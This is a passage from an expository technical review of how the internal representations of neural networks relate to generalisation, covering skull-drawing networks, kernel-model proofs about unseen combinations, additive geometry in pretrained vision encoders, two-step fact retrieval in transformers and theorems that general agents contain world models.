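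The markers' advantage is less impressive than it looks from those figures. The 37% appears to include the classifiers for which the markers were inconclusive. On the same 126 comparisons, choosing by test accuracy was right about 32% of the time. But the markers favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 classifiers, and always choosing the older weights would have been right 67% of the time. The markers' six-point lead over that rule comes entirely from one classifier. The experiment is good evidence that higher test accuracy can come with less reusable features, but weaker evidence that the markers can be used to tell good weights from bad ones in individual cases.

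The forecast also concerns generalisation to new classes. Every new dataset had different classes, so Chou and colleagues fitted a new readout for each and measured how well the features could be used to tell those classes apart. When they kept the original classes and readout and corrupted the images with noise or blur, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Untrained networks also have high dimension but generalise poorly, so the markers are only useful for comparing trained networks with similar accuracy.

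### Networks with the same outputs and different insides

All of these forecasts assume that a network's internal organisation affects more than its current answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear example of how much that organisation can vary. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so one picture shows everything the network does, and another can show the activity of any single unit.

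The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. The researchers converted it into a standard layered network, then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same design to reproduce its picture of a skull, and the two pictures look identical.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving a recognisable skull, whereas such changes distorted the whole picture in the trained network. The contrast remained when the researchers changed weights in random directions, so it doesn't depend on examining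 single units or weights.

They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do what one could do, such as drawing the two sides of the face, and entangled because changing one part of the picture also disturbs others. They propose that conventional training tends to produce such representations in large models too, and that these harm creativity, further learning, and generalisation where training data are sparse. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the idea in causal terms, with two representations that are equivalent on observed data but disagree under intervention.

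The skulls show that networks with identical outputs can have very different internal structures. They don't show which network generalises better, because both give the right colour for every pixel and there is no new data to compare them on. Changing a network's weights is also a different test from changing its data. The comparison may also favour the Picbreeder network, because the site's visitors chose among pictures made by small changes to a network. That process could select for networks in which small changes have sensible effects.

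For language models, Kumar, Clune and colleagues cite inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten each time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. The researchers take this as a sign that the model used different mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but they point out that better coverage could hide the fracture without removing it. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test through behaviour alone, because a correct answer doesn't count against it.

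The claim about further learning is easier to test, since learning does change the weights. One could fine-tune both skull networks on a left half with a wider eye and see whether the right eye widens too.

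## What representations need in order to handle new combinations

The skull networks show how much two networks can differ in internal organisation, but not which organisation a given ability requires. Proofs link organisation to ability for one kind of shift, in which familiar parts appear in new combinations. A structure is necessary for an ability if every model with the ability has the structure, and sufficient if every model with the structure has the ability. Many experiments show only that models with more of the structure tend to do better, which is weaker than showing necessity or sufficiency.

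### Separate factors and mixed results

An old idea in machine learning is that a network should represent each property of its input separately. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2023) describes disentangled representations as ones that separately encode the factors that generated the data, such as an object's shape, colour and position. Many researchers expected these representations to help with new combinations of factors, because a readout for shape could then ignore colour.

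Some experiments found that separating the factors helped, but Montero and colleagues in 2021 and Schott and colleagues in 2022 found that it did not bring the expected generalisation. Later theory suggests why the results differed.

### What a readout can do with an unseen pair

The smallest case has two properties with two values each. Write 1 for red and 0 for blue, and 1 for square and 0 for circle, so that (1, 0) is a red circle. Suppose the activations for each picture are the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its shape. The activations for the red square are then those for the red circle, plus those for the blue square, minus those for the blue circle. The output v of any linear readout has to follow the same equation:

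v(1, 1) = v(1, 0) + v(0, 1) − v(0, 0)

Once a readout fits the other three pictures, its output for the red square is fixed. Suppose the task is to add up points, with 5 for red, 3 for square and nothing for blue or circle. The training values are 5 for the red circle, 3 for the blue square and 0 for the blue circle, and the readout gives 5 + 3 − 0 = 8 for the red square, which is correct.

Now suppose the task is exclusive-or, where the answer is 1 if the picture is red or square but not both, and 0 otherwise. The training values are 1, 1 and 0, so the readout gives 2 for the red square, but the right answer is 0. The representation is the same in both tasks, and a probe could read either property from it perfectly.

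A nonlinear layer would let the network learn exclusive-or if it saw all four pictures. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, prove that for a broad class of models such a layer doesn't remove the restriction on unseen pairs. Their models have a fixed representation and a trained linear readout. They assume that the similarity K of two inputs, meaning the dot product of their representations, depends only on how many parts the inputs share. A red circle is then exactly as similar to a red square as it is to a blue circle. Gradient descent on the readout leads to predictions of the form

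f(x) = a₁·K(x, x₁) + a₂·K(x, x₂) + … + aₙ·K(x, xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs and training sets the weights a₁ to aₙ. Models of this form are called kernel models, and very wide networks whose representations hardly change during training behave much like them.

If the red square is missing from the training data, each training input shares its colour, its shape or neither, but never both. The sum therefore splits into a constant, a contribution from the red inputs and a contribution from the square ones. Whatever nonlinear layers produced the representation, the prediction is a value for "red" plus a value for "square". For a pair that did occur in training there is an extra term for that pair, which lets the model fit any training labels. (The answer of exactly 2 for exclusive-or requires a representation that is purely a sum. If the representation also has features for particular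 pairs, the number can be smaller.)

The same arithmetic rules out some simple reasoning. Suppose a model has to judge whether two items belong to the same hidden group, so from A = B and B = C it should infer A = C. Let A and C be in one group and D and F in another, with none of the pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C in the training data. The model should score A–C and D–F high, and A–F and D–C low. It can't, because each score is a value for the first item plus a value for the second, so the first two scores must add up to the same total as the last two. The model can infer A > C from A > B and B > C, because this takes only one number per item, added for the first item and subtracted for the second.

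*Learning with Hidden Factorial Structure* (Arnal, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives a compatible condition for tasks whose answers also have parts. If one part of the answer depends only on colour and another only on shape, a network that can recover both properties can handle a red square after seeing another red object and another square. But if a part of the answer depends on colour and shape jointly, the network must have seen that combination.

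Recovering the parts from a sum can take very little data. With ten parts of ten possible values each, there are ten billion possible inputs, but about 100 examples could be enough to learn a linear map that does this if the representation has at least 100 dimensions. This doesn't work if the network learns a separate vector for each whole input, because the vector for an input that never occurred in training keeps its random starting value.

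### Leaks and shortcuts

Even when the right answer is a sum, a kernel model may learn the wrong values. Lippl and Stachenfeld illustrate this with pairs of symbols that stand for the numbers from −4 to 4, where the model has to output the total. Suppose the training data contain only the 17 pairs that include a zero, out of 81. The model fits these perfectly, but for every other pair it predicts m times the true total, where

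m = p·S / (1 + (p − 2)·S)

Here p is the number of symbols that appear with every other symbol in training, which is 1 in this example. S is the share of the representation that encodes each single symbol. It is 0.5 if the representation is purely a sum, and lower if part of the representation encodes specific pairs. With S = 0.4, m is 0.67, so the model predicts 2.67 for 3 + 1. If −4, 0 and 4 all appear with every other symbol, p is 3, m is 0.86 and the prediction is 3.43, even though the pair 3 and 1 is still not in the training data. At S = 0.5 the prediction is exactly 4.

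The error arises because gradient descent finds the readout with the smallest weights that fit the data, and this readout spreads its weights across all the available features. Features for specific pairs therefore supply part of the answer in training, and that part is missing for a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In the limit of a very deep network with random weights and a standard nonlinearity, only the features for whole combinations remain, and the model becomes a look-up table.

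Shortcuts can also make a model fail even when it could express the right rule. In another of their tasks, each input has a context and two features, and each feature points to category 1 or category 2. The right answer is the first feature's category in context 1 and the second feature's category in context 2. The hardest version omits from training every case in which the first feature points to 2 and the second to 1. In the remaining cases, a model that always answers "1" in context 1 and "2" in context 2 is right two-thirds of the time, but it is wrong in every omitted case.

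On this version, the kernel models got either all or none of the omitted cases right, depending on details such as the network's depth and type of nonlinearity. When training left out fewer combinations, the context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, and many more designs succeeded. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity to small design choices could explain why studies of disentangled representations had conflicting results.

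They also tested standard deep networks, whose representations do change during training, on images made by joining several digits or small photographs. A sum of values for the parts and combinations seen in training predicted the networks' answers well. In the addition task, the answers for new pairs were roughly proportional to the true totals but too small. They improved when training covered more pairs, and also when the two digits were further apart, which makes it harder for a convolutional network to encode the digits as a unit. In the context task, the networks did better than chance on the easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest.

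These experiments support the theory's account of leaks and shortcuts, but they used only tasks that kernel models can express, so they don't show that deep networks must fail at exclusive-or or at inferring group membership. The proof doesn't apply to networks that learn new features during training, and Lippl and Stachenfeld give an early example of a learning mechanism that overcomes the restriction.

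### When a sum of parts is necessary

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from the opposite end. They suppose that a model does recognise familiar concepts in new combinations, and ask what its representation must look like. The model has a frozen encoder and one linear readout per concept, and success means meeting three requirements:

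- **Divisibility:** for every combination of concept values, there is some point in activation space to which the readouts assign exactly those values.
- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations are right on all combinations.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

In the main theorem, each concept has two values, so k concepts have 2^k combinations. The rule for permitted training sets has two versions. One permits every set with one more than half of the combinations, and the other permits every set of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts, these sets contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations, respectively. The readouts learn by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

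Under these conditions, the activations of a model that meets all three requirements must be a sum of vectors, one for each concept. The vector that changes one concept must also be at right angles to the vector that changes any other.

The proof is easiest to follow with two colours and two shapes, where both rules permit any three of the four pictures. Gradient descent converges on the boundary with the widest margin. If the red square is missing, the red circle is the only red example, so it must lie on the edge of the margin. Likewise, leaving out any other picture puts the remaining picture of that colour on an edge. Stability means that the colour readout is the same whichever picture is missing, so all four pictures lie on an edge of the margin. Changing a picture's shape therefore doesn't change its colour score.

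The widest-margin readout also points along the shortest line between the red and blue examples. Uselis and colleagues show algebraically that this line joins two pictures of the same shape. Its direction and length depend only on the readout, so turning blue into red adds the same vector for circles and squares. Shape doesn't affect the colour score, so changing the shape adds a vector at right angles to the colour vector.

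A classifier can fail on a new combination even when each picture's representation is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, if those parts are not at right angles. Suppose the blue circle is at (0, 0), the red circle at (1, 0), the blue square at (0.8, 1) and the red square at (1.8, 1). Changing blue to red always adds (1, 0), and changing a circle to a square always adds (0.8, 1). The rule "x − 0.8y above 0.5" identifies red correctly in all four pictures. But if the red circle is missing from training, the closest red and blue examples are the two squares, and the widest-margin rule is "x above 1.3", which misclassifies the red circle as blue. If changing a circle to a square added (0, 1) instead, training on any three of the pictures would give the rule "x above 0.5", which classifies all four correctly.

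Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for two-valued concepts. If the activations are a sum of parts, and the parts for different concepts are at right angles, gradient descent meets all three requirements. For example, any set with more than half of the combinations must contain two that differ only in colour, and that pair is enough to determine the colour readout. With more than two values per concept, or without the right angles, they show only that suitable readouts can be constructed from the parts, and gradient descent may not find those readouts.

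The reverse result also covers only readouts that identify the concepts themselves. A representation can have exactly the right geometry for identifying colour and shape, and a readout of their exclusive-or can still give 2, although the correct value is always 0 or 1.

The argument that this geometry is necessary depends heavily on assuming stability, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. Without stability, linear readouts can classify every combination correctly even if the activations are not a sum of parts, because the boundaries can pass very close to the data or move when the training set changes. In practice, developers train an encoder once on one dataset and only need good accuracy, so a useful model could fall well short of the required geometry.

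Even without the stability condition, the activations need at least k dimensions for linear readouts to classify every combination of k concepts correctly, regardless of how many values each concept has. This fits the earlier examples in which superposition made linear probes fail on new combinations.

### How close pretrained image models come

Uselis and colleagues looked for this geometry in three families of pretrained models. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, while DINO learns from images alone. The test images came from three collections in which concepts such as an object's shape, size, colour and position are known.

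To find the vector for a concept value, they averaged the centred activations of all images with that value. They then measured how well sums of these vectors matched the activations of individual images. This comparison covered only the part of the activation space that the concept probes use, with its directions rescaled to equal variance.

| Measure | Pretrained models | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
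| R² of the sum of parts | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Average similarity of directions for different concepts (0 = right angles) | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |

The R² ranges overlap because they cover different datasets, but on the same data the pretrained models always scored above the random baseline. Directions for changes within one concept had an average similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55, which is far from parallel but much more alike than directions for different concepts. The pretrained models therefore have part of the predicted structure, but that structure does not account for a large share of the variation.

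The researchers then trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations they had not seen. Models with a higher R² were more accurate on all three collections. The correlation persisted when the researchers trained the probes on other fractions, from 0.1% to 99.9%.

This correlation doesn't show that the additive structure causes the better accuracy. More capable models may have both for other reasons, and many of the models compared are variants from the same few families. The experiments also fall outside the theorem's conditions, since many of the concepts had more than two values and a training set with 10% of the combinations is not one of the two kinds the theorem permits. The results do support using R² to compare encoders, but computing it this way requires images with known concept values in many combinations. Anyone with such images could measure accuracy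 on held-out combinations directly.

The structure seems to come from variety in the training data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* found that networks generalised better when they saw more different combinations, but not when they saw more images of the same combinations. Greater variety also moved their representations towards a sum of parts. Similarly, in the kernel theory, covering more pairs reduces the memorisation leak, and covering more contexts and features weakens the shortcut.

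### Facts stored at the wrong depth

Combining two facts is harder than recognising two properties at once, because the answer to one step is the input to the next. For example, a model given "Anna's mother is Beth" and "Beth was born in Cairo" should infer that Anna's mother was born in Cairo. In 2024, Wang and colleagues studied this by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts and some of the conclusions that follow from them. They continued training long after the models fitted the data perfectly.

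With enough training, the models could combine two facts to draw a new conclusion if those facts had been used in other two-step conclusions during training. They failed when the facts had appeared in training only on their own, even though they knew those facts. On a different task, such as comparing two people's ages, the models succeeded with both kinds of fact.

Wang and colleagues traced the difference to which layers retrieve the facts. For a two-step conclusion, the lower layers retrieve the first fact and the upper layers retrieve the second. If a fact never served as a second step in training, the model doesn't learn to store it in the upper layers, so the second step can't retrieve it. For a comparison, the lower layers retrieve both ages in parallel and the upper layers only compare them, so a single copy of each fact in the lower layers is enough.

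Probing the lower layers could show that the model has learned both facts, and an intervention could confirm that it uses them to answer simple questions. Neither test would show that the second fact is unavailable at the depth where the model needs it to answer a two-step question. The additive theories don't cover this kind of failure because they treat the representation as a single vector that a readout uses once.

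### Agents that must contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of long goals must have learned a world model. They define this as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the theorem, the agent can already see the state, so the world model describes only how the state changes.

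The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules in which every state is reachable from every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's success rate on each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

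√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives a procedure for extracting these estimates. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability when the agent pushes it. We offer the agent two goals, and its first action commits it to one of them. Both goals involve pushing the door 100 times, but one requires it to open at most k times and the other requires it to open more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. If it chooses "more than k" for small values of k and switches to "at most k" at around k = 30, the door opens about 30% of the time.

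For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9) has nearly the same bound if it can pursue goals with 1,001 steps. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, and the first agent's n and δ, the bound is 0.015. This is larger than the event's probability, so the agent need not have learned that the event is possible.

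Richens and colleagues also prove that their theorem depends on the length of the goals. An agent can be optimal for every goal that its next action settles without its choices revealing any useful information about the transition probabilities. This resembles the taxi models, which almost always made legal turns but had no coherent map. They also failed after detours, so they lacked the general competence that the theorem assumes.

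The original theorem covers agents that see the whole state and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. For agents that sometimes act at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half and gives less accurate estimates, but the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

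These theorems show that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not how the agent's activations represent it. The transition probabilities could be spread across the network in a form that no linear probe can decode, and the agent need not use them as a separate component when it acts. Whether a probe succeeds or fails is therefore not a test of the theorems.

An accurate world model does not guarantee good performance, because an agent also has to turn knowledge of the environment into good choices. In the tests by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, LeWM predicted the cart and pole much better than TD-MPC2 but earned less reward. The theorem also assumes that the rules of the environment stay fixed, so a world model that is accurate in the theorem's sense may be wrong once they change. The theorem is more informative about failure, because if an agent's choices imply badly wrong transition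 probabilities, there must be some long goals in that environment at which it does much worse than the best possible agent.
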